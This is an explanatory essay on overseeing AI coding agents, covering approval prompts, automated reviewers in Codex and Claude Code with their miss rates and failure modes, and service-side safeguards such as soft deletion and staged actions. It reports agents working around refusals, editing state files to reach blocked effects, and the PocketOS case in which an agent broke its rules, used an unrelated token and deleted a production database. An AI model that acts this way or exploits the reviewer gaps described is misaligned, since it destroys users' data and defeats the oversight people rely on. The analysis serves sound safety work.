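Asking for approval before each action works worst on long tasks. If a job needs 300 approvals, and the agent works for 10 seconds before each prompt and the user takes 5 seconds to answer it, the job lasts 75 minutes. The user spends 25 of those minutes answering and 50 waiting, in 10-second stretches too short for other work. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

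People appear to approve fewer actions as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic says the gap is likely because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

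Approving a plan replaces the 300 decisions with one, but the user then has to trust the agent to follow it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Many worked hard to agree on a plan, and several then judged the finished work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said he didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the result. For developers who work this way, approving the plan may be the only real check on the job.

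Checkpoints during the task are a compromise. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end, since an early error can spread and force a restart. Asking only before irreversible actions would reduce the number of prompts much further. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, which is Anthropic's average, a 300-step task would need two or three prompts. But the host program would have to recognise those actions in advance, and a job of sending 300 emails would still need 300 prompts or some way of grouping them.

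Refusing a request may also not achieve what the user intended. An interviewee in the same study was using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. He refused several requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. An agent that finds another way after a refusal may be doing what the user wants, or it may be doing the forbidden thing by other means. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. Without that option, a user has to recognise and refuse every variation the agent tries.

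### Watching work that is fast or out of sight

Management by exception depends on somebody watching, or looking in time. When an agent processes ten emails a second, even a user staring at the screen is too late to interrupt it. On slower work, the user has time to act but often isn't looking.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. They gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards, which is reasonable when a task is short and nothing leaves the developer's machine. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often through an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long, which would not reveal a mistake that finishes quickly.

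Some also found that stepping in didn't work very well. One developer said an agent he tried to redirect "doesn't get back on track", so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. If that is typical, interrupting can prevent further damage but saves less of the work than its supporters hope. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and newer agents may respond better to correction.

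A year later, 69% of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues reported that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But 40% reported letting agents run with little active monitoring, and 31% reported reviewing changes step by step. Respondents could choose several answers, and at least ten of the 107 must have reported both intervening when necessary and monitoring little. They presumably check on agents occasionally, or monitor some tasks more closely than others. The phrase "when necessary" also doesn't specify how they find out that they need to intervene.

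It is hardest to find out what an agent is doing when subagents do the work. One interviewee said "you can't really perceive" what subagents are doing or which instructions they are following. Even a complete display of actions can leave out the choices behind them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring systems can find consequential choices that an agent made during a long task but didn't point out to the user, including assumptions it made because its instructions were incomplete. If a user asks for a report on last year's sales and the agent decides to leave out refunds, neither a list of its commands nor an approval prompt before each one is likely to reveal that decision.

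An agent can make up for some of this inattention by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it, but cautioned that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Auto mode, the default, now removes some of these pauses along with most approval prompts, because it encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions depend on them.

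## Handing the review to a second model

Approving actions and watching for mistakes both depend on a person paying attention at the right moment. Supporters of a third approach want an automated reviewer, rather than a person, to check risky actions before they run. They would involve a person only when the agent can't find a way forward that the reviewer allows.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built automated reviewers into their programming agents. OpenAI's is the Auto-review setting in Codex, and Anthropic's is auto mode in Claude Code.

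### The case for an automated reviewer

A reviewer model can answer within seconds at any hour without tiring. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode blocked most of the dangerous commands that paid testers approved in an experiment.

Supporters also argue that frequent prompts drive people to switch the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how Codex users respond to frequent prompts. Some turn on Full Access mode, in which nothing on their computer restricts the agent, and some approve commands they don't understand. Others write broad rules to stop the prompts. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which lets an agent do almost anything by putting it in a Python script.

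Anthropic found the same pattern among its customers. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code users in the terminal had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is no review. The argument for an automated reviewer is weaker for someone who reads every command, and Anthropic conceded in March 2026 that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for that person.

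Handing over the review also saves people time. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because busy developers are more likely to turn it on.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but can't reach the internet. Suppose a user asks it to repair the checkout page of a shop's website. Codex can edit the page and run local tests without asking anyone. If it then needs to download a missing software package, OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets out what happens:

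1. Codex requests permission to cross the sandbox boundary.
2. The host program sends the request to the reviewer instead of the user. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job.
3. The reviewer reads the request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and some tool results but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing.
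4. The reviewer allows or denies the download and gives a reason.
5. After an approval, the work continues. After a denial, the host tells the agent to find a materially safer route, or else to stop and ask the user.

The instruction after a denial also forbids reaching the same outcome by a workaround. The model might ignore that instruction, so Codex also ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer times out, the host tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

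A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. An employer can write part of the policy, so the user doesn't always make the final decision.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex ran 9,280 of them inside the sandbox with no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone, and answering alone would have taken an hour at 5 seconds each.

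The snapshot measures interruptions, so it can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did damage. For safety, OpenAI used mostly artificial cases, because its own traffic contains few dangerous ones. Trębacz and colleagues report the reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous cases it correctly denied:

| Test | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| The agent oversteps while trying to help, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible | 90.3% |
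| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads) aimed at running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection of every kind tested, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| The hard part of MonitoringBench, a set of whole agent runs | 96.1% |

The first row matters most to an ordinary user, and it means roughly one overstep in ten gets through. When the reviewer let injected deletions through, OpenAI's researchers often agreed that they weren't serious enough to block. The MonitoringBench figure is scored more leniently than the others, because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would have denied any action in it, even one that came after the damage was done.

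According to OpenAI, the user was still the default reviewer in Codex in May 2026, and Auto-review had to be turned on in settings. Within OpenAI, most use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, already ran with Auto-review on.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode decides what to review by the type of action, whether or not the agent is in a sandbox. Anthropic describes a fixed order, in which the first matching step applies:

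1. Claude Code follows the user's own rules to allow, deny or ask about certain actions. It sets aside broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. It allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, the reviewing model. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
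4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries something safer.

In the checkout example, Claude could rewrite the page without review, and the classifier would examine the command that puts the page online. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from releasing software to customers, mass-deleting data in cloud storage, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, or sending sensitive data to outsiders.

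The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through the case only if the first flags the action. In March 2026, Anthropic measured the effect of this design on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%.

The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the latter figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

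In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the change's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

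Under the current rules, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history Claude may overwrite. This consent normally covers only one action. By contrast, if a user tells Claude not to publish anything until they have looked at it, the classifier blocks publishing until the user lifts that limit, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code can drop the message that set it when condensing a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule to anyone who needs certainty.

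Auto mode brings a person back in a few situations:

- **After one block**, Claude Code shows a notification, and the user can approve the action so that Claude may retry it.
- **After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session**, auto mode pauses and the ordinary approval prompts return. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on.
- **In an unattended run**, there is usually nobody to prompt. After repeated blocks, Claude keeps working without the blocked action.

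When Anthropic's server reviews a session, Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict, so a broken connection blocks the action. Ten responses in a row without a verdict can end the turn. *Claude Code v2.1.337* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news item on the version released on 4 December, reports that unattended runs now also end with an error code if auto mode can't check an action. A developer who returns later can then at least see that something went wrong.

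The classifier checks a subagent's task before it starts, each of its actions by the same rules, and its work when it finishes. The last check can only attach a warning to the subagent's report, since the work is already done. Scripts get less scrutiny if the user turns on Claude Code's Code Mode, which is different from Docker's feature of the same name. The classifier then reads the script once, and the calls inside it run without further review unless one of the user's rules stops them. Like a person who approves a script, the classifier judges it without seeing its results.

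### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option, aimed mainly at people who would otherwise skip prompts altogether. It then expanded quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
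| By 28 September | Default on every plan, for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code |
| Late October | Planned default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

The first two dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The September date is the latest possible date, because *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already discussed the new version that day.

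When Anthropic announced the new default, it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. The default doesn't enforce this advice. The classifier blocks production releases at first, but a user can clear the block by naming the release in the chat, and after that nobody has to read the exact command. To follow the advice, a user has to switch to Manual mode or write a rule that always prompts for approval.

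### What the comparison of real sessions shows

Anthropic supported the change with data from real use. It took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review from May to June 2026, using only those from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on both how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

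Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This comparison is observational because developers chose which mode to use, and they may have chosen differently for different work. If they preferred manual approval for live databases and auto mode for experiments, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. Careful people may also prefer manual approval, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

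The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. These counts are invented, but they are compatible with the published percentages.

A third difficulty is that a harmful action counted under "manual approval" may never have been shown to a person. In Manual mode, a broad rule for Python commands lets them run without a prompt, while auto mode sets that rule aside. Some of the gap could therefore come from actions that nobody was asked about. The result would still favour auto mode over manual approval as people actually use it, but it wouldn't show that the classifier judges actions better than an attentive person.

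### Developers testing their own reviewers

Most of the favourable figures come from the companies that sell the agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) criticises such self-tests for covering one agent on a closed set of cases. Willison prefers auto mode to constant prompting but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

Anthropic replies that it had outsiders test the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

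Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 720 attempted prompt injections, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no reviewer, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. The same test is better evidence for OpenAI's design. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, though some of that improvement may be due to the sandbox. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

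Researchers outside the companies have reported much worse results on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in running servers and releasing software. The user's goal was clear in each, but the request didn't specify which systems the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

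Part of the cause was that the classifier never checks edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command for a clean-up job was missing, agents edited the files that record the system's state and got the same effect. But even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

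Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. The two results suggest that a reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on whether the danger is visible in the request and the command. A developer can't apply a miss rate measured on obvious leaks to a vague instruction such as "remove the old servers".

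### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If both models misread an instruction in the same way, the reviewer approves the mistake. In Auto-review, one Codex agent checks another, and auto mode's separate classifier runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, which is related to the models it checks.

The two companies try to limit this in different ways. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its classifier's input so that they can't sway its decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at catching oversteps. Without it, however, the classifier often can't check facts. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123", for example, the classifier can't check whether that name came from a search or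 the agent made it up. OpenAI includes tool results and the agent's visible updates in its reviewer's input, which gives the reviewer more facts but also more material that could mislead it.

Using models from different companies wouldn't solve the problem by itself. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with an agent from the Chinese developer Z.ai and a classifier from OpenAI. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command started a tool that deleted or overwrote the user's files. For example, `make clean` normally removes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code as well. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran in a different host program with no approval step. The classifier couldn't determine from the command what the tool would do.

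Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the reviewer what changed. With the same agent and reviewer models, harm fell to 6.9%. In the researchers' own host program, the median decision took 3.2 seconds, and the reviewer wrongly blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. Because neither model was Anthropic's, the experiment tests the design of auto mode more than the product that customers use. It is good evidence that reviewers need better information, but the method only covers effects that stay inside the copy, so it doesn't cover actions such as sending an email.

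### No firm guarantee

Unlike a rule that blocks all internet access, a reviewing model may allow an action today that it blocked yesterday. Trębacz and colleagues write that deliberate attempts to mislead Auto-review sometimes succeeded, and that they don't expect such systems to give deterministic guarantees. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intent.

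The usual response is to set fixed limits on the reviewer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company configuration that turns on Auto-review but also requires the sandbox and blocks destinations that Codex shouldn't reach. Anthropic has "hard denies", such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But the classifier still has to recognise the action as a leak, so only a fixed rule or a sandbox removes the dependence on a model's judgement.

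### What happens to the person's judgement

With an automated reviewer, the user also answers fewer questions and has less context for each one. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user had to answer three questions in 10,000 actions, while manual approval would have shown them 720 boundary requests. Having not seen those requests, the user may not know what the agent has been doing for the past hour when a question arrives. In Claude Code, the prompts can return after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, when the session has become hard to understand.

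Supporters can reply that approving hundreds of routine actions was never good training for judging a dangerous one, and that people who are asked only three questions have time to think about each. But they may not use that time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who gave their agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without looking closely. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that delegation caused the inattention, but it suggests that people who are more willing to hand over routine decisions may also look less closely at the few that still reach them.

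## Delaying or undoing actions in the system they affect

Approval prompts, stop buttons and automated reviewers sit between an agent and its tools, so they protect only against calls that pass through them. A fourth approach puts the protection in the database, bank or mail service that the agent acts on. Its supporters want that service to delay destructive actions or keep the means to reverse them, no matter who requests them.

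In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that when an agent wipes a database, the tools have failed rather than the agent. He thinks people should be able to delegate database work without risking the whole database. He wrote this on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools, so he has a product to promote, but a customer who lost his data in April 2026 came to a similar conclusion.

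### The founder's account of the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which those firms relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in an X post that begins "An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data".

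According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, on Railway, the company's hosting provider.

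To do so, the agent needed an API token, a secret code that identifies a program to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent Railway one request, and Railway's API deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume's backups were stored in the same volume and were deleted with it, which left him with a three-month-old backup.

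Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

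When Crane posted, he had been waiting 30 hours for an answer, and the software was running again with three months of data missing. News reports often wrongly describe this as a 30-hour outage. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane also published the agent's written explanation, which states that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Models generate such explanations afterwards, on request, so they are weak evidence of why an agent acted. The rules quoted in the explanation are more informative. They prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, and Crane says they match Cursor's instructions and his own project's rules. He concludes that the services an agent calls have to enforce such limits, because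 a model can violate its instructions.

### Railway's account and what it changed

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the request as it would any other with a valid token. Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, its web control panel, had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

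Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose, and that the one in this case had access to the whole account. Railway's *Public API* does list tokens limited to one workspace or one environment. A token for the staging environment alone would probably have kept the agent out of production. But when dimau asked for a read-only token for an agent in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* in August 2026, he or she was told that Railway has none.

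Crane believed the backups were gone, whereas Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, though he doesn't specify which copy Railway used to recover the data.

Abdelwahab calls the API route "legacy", but ten days before the incident Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still listed it among its ordinary examples, with a note that it permanently deletes the volume. Another customer, antjanlaban (2026), had already reported in *Postgress volume lost* on 13 April that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same call while trying to fix a database that wouldn't start. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The post doesn't mention an agent, and the customer seems to have made the mistake personally, which supports the case for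 protecting data regardless of who sends the request.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour window to volumes deleted through the API, a change it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). It also began to delay deleting the backups. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers create tokens.

This kind of window is called soft deletion: the service marks something as deleted but keeps the data for a time. An earlier post by Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains the steps:

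1. Railway marks the volume with the time at which it will destroy it.
2. It emails the customer's administrators.
3. It waits 48 hours for an order to cancel.
4. If the order comes, Railway removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data on the disk.

The simplified code in that post deletes a volume immediately unless the calling code requests a delay. This default is risky because a developer could add a new route and forget to request the delay, and deletions through that route would then be immediate. It would be safer for the service to delay every deletion, with no option for the caller to waive the delay.

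The window also has drawbacks. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user reports that they could not set up a replacement service because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit.

### Why this covers background and batched calls

An approval prompt appears only if the request passes through the program that shows it. Railway's dashboard asked for confirmation before it deleted a project, but the PocketOS agent never opened the dashboard. A delay in the service applies to every request, whether it comes from the dashboard, a script, a subagent or someone using a stolen token.

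The earlier script deletes 200 customers, including 30 it should have kept. If the database keeps deleted records for a week, the user can look through the 200 names the next morning and restore the 30. This works equally well if a scheduled task deleted them overnight without a prompt.

Soft deletion extends the user's deadline for intervening from a fraction of a second to a week. The user also doesn't need to stop the agent, because the data can be restored after it finishes.

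Somebody still has to review the deletions, however, because the database receives 200 valid requests and has no way to identify the ones the user would regret. It could draw attention to the deletions by sending one message that lists all 200, whereas 200 separate messages would probably go unread.

The right length for the window depends on how soon somebody is likely to notice the mistake. Crane noticed almost at once, so 48 hours would have been ample. But the agent deleted his database on a Friday afternoon, and staff at a company that closes for the weekend would not have noticed until Monday, after the window had ended on Sunday.

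### Holding an action before it takes effect

Soft deletion hides data first and destroys it later. For an email or a payment, a service can instead wait before acting, which is called delayed commitment. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on agent security, proposes deciding whether to allow an action when its effect would become irreversible, rather than when the agent proposes it. Its monitor can release an action, refuse it, or defer it until more is known. Deferring causes little delay while the agent has other work to do, but any work that depends on a reply from the outside party has to wait.

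Several services already use delays, with very different lengths:

| Service | What it holds | Longest hold | What happens if nobody steps in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail's Undo Send | An outgoing email | 30 seconds | Gmail sends the email |
| UK banks | A payment they suspect involves fraud | Four business days | The bank has to pay or refuse |
| Railway | A deleted volume | 48 hours | Railway destroys the volume |
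| Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 6 May 2010 | All trading in one futures contract | 5 seconds | Trading resumes |

Gmail lets users delay sending a message by 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, after which they can't recall it. The delay is part of Gmail's website and apps, so an agent that clicks Send in a browser gets it, but one that sends mail through Google's API doesn't unless a developer builds it in. Railway's dashboard and API differed in the same way.

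UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the business day after they receive the order. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it. If a criminal tricked an agent into paying a fake invoice, the bank could use this power. It couldn't hold the payment when the charity's agent misread £1,200 as £12,000, because nobody had been dishonest. To cover honest mistakes, the charity would need its own rule, such as a day's wait on any payment over £5,000.

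The trading pause happened during the "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A large fund was using an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace set without regard to price. According to a joint report by US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the exchange's safeguard automatically stopped trading in the contract at 2:45:28 pm. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and then began to recover.

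The pause applied to everyone's trading programs at once and didn't depend on their cooperation. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the run of automatic sales and giving buyers time to return. It covered only that one contract, and many individual shares kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier.

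### Staging a whole task

A service can also stage changes, collecting several and releasing them together. In Railway's dashboard, a user can add a service, change a setting and remove a database, then review all three changes before any of them takes effect. The user can see how the changes fit together, which a separate delay on each wouldn't show.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole agent task. The system makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy, called shadow state, and holds emails and other outgoing actions in an outbox. The agent can read its own changes and keep working. At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together and either releases or discards it.

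One test of Cordon resembles the customer clean-up. An agent runs a tidy-up command that is allowed in its folder but deletes many files. Cordon holds all the deletions before any take effect, so it can count them, find that they exceed a limit, and cancel them all.

Across 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before it became final. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 and detected another 5 too late. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kind of risk Cordon checks for, which shows up only across several steps, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds of mistake.

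Cordon also runs on the agent's side, where the host program sends out tool calls. It blocks or records tools that it can't supervise, but it can't control requests that reach a service by another route. Staging actions in the service itself avoids this weakness, although each service then has information about only its own part of the task.

### Restoring and compensating

If an action has already taken effect, the simplest remedy is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the system's state saved before the action. But restoring it can also erase work that people did after the agent's mistake.

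Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files that someone else had since changed. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests. A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, after it, and now. In the four tests where the agent and the other person had changed different paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. In the other four, both had changed the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

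They found a worse result with Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the history and kept the agent's. An undo tool therefore needs to check, before it runs, whether anything has changed since the mistake.

Restoring one system can also make its records inconsistent with those in other systems. After Crane restored the three-month-old backup, his newest customers were missing from his database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected it to take weeks to reconcile the records.

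Sometimes nobody can restore the earlier state, and the best remedy is a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for this, the saga, in 1987. It pairs each step in a long job with a step that offsets it. If a step fails, the system offsets the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, describes recent systems that adapt the method to agents, including SagaLLM, which plans the offsetting steps in advance.

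Compensation isn't the same as undoing. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if some other action *a*⁻¹ cancels it exactly:

*exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id*

The action *a*⁻¹ undoes *a* if doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as if neither had happened. Cancelling a flight doesn't meet this condition if the airline keeps a £40 fee, and neither does apologising for an email that gave the wrong price. A saga also starts compensating only when a step fails, so if the agent successfully books a hotel in the wrong city, the booking stays in place until somebody notices.

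Many agent systems have no way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%.

### What a delay or an undo can't fix

An agent can't undo a disclosure once someone has read it. Suppose an agent investigating a fault copies a password from a log into a message to an outside contractor. Deleting the message doesn't help if the contractor has already seen it. The company can compensate for the leak by changing the password, but it couldn't change a customer's medical history if that leaked. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat sending content to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the message. Delaying a message helps only if somebody stops it before it is sent.

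Undo can also fail in ways the user doesn't expect. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and restored nothing from a rich text editor in any of the three. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that before a user rolls back an agent's work, the interface should show which steps it can reverse and clearly mark those it can't. Otherwise people may allow a risky action because they have seen an undo button.

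A delay protects people only if they know about it. In August 2026, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway kept reporting a volume as deleted while still listing it. The user tried to delete it several more times before learning that it was in the 48-hour window. Railway had emailed a restoration link, but it didn't mention the window in the success message or show this kind of volume on the dashboard. Somebody who had deleted the volume by mistake could easily have assumed it was gone for good and missed the chance to restore it. An agent in meirelon's position might do more damage by concluding that the deletion had failed and looking for a method with no delay.

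Railway has at least one method that bypasses its delay, which is wiping a volume. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) asked for help with a lost volume in May, and the reply was that a deleted volume has a grace period but a wiped one has "no path forward". In early December, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent with the database password could also empty every table without deleting the volume, so the 48-hour grace period wouldn't apply.

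Broad credentials make actions harder to undo, because the permission that lets an agent delete data may also let it delete the backups. Madden mentions an agent that deleted a database on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes a separate program to carry out irreversible actions once a person has approved them. The proposal depends on that program holding the necessary credential and the agent never having it. Many sandboxes don't meet this condition, because they leave the user's credentials accessible to the agent. A company can protect backups the same way, by keeping a copy in a separate account and never storing that account's credentials on a machine the agent uses.

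## How long people take to notice, decide and respond

Delaying an email or a payment protects people only if they can respond in time. If the veto window is too short, the action goes ahead before anyone has understood it, but if it's too long, the agent's work loses its value. Supporters of exception need a window that avoids both problems, and supporters of consent doubt that one exists for the actions that matter. They disagree partly about how many seconds or hours people need, which researchers have measured most thoroughly in studies of driving.

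### Takeover times in automated cars

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads but hand back control when they meet a situation they can't handle. The car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol, and the driver has to stop what they are doing and drive. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses the button that takes control.

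*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies covering 4,556 participants in total. The mean of the 520 average takeover times, each for a different condition, was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

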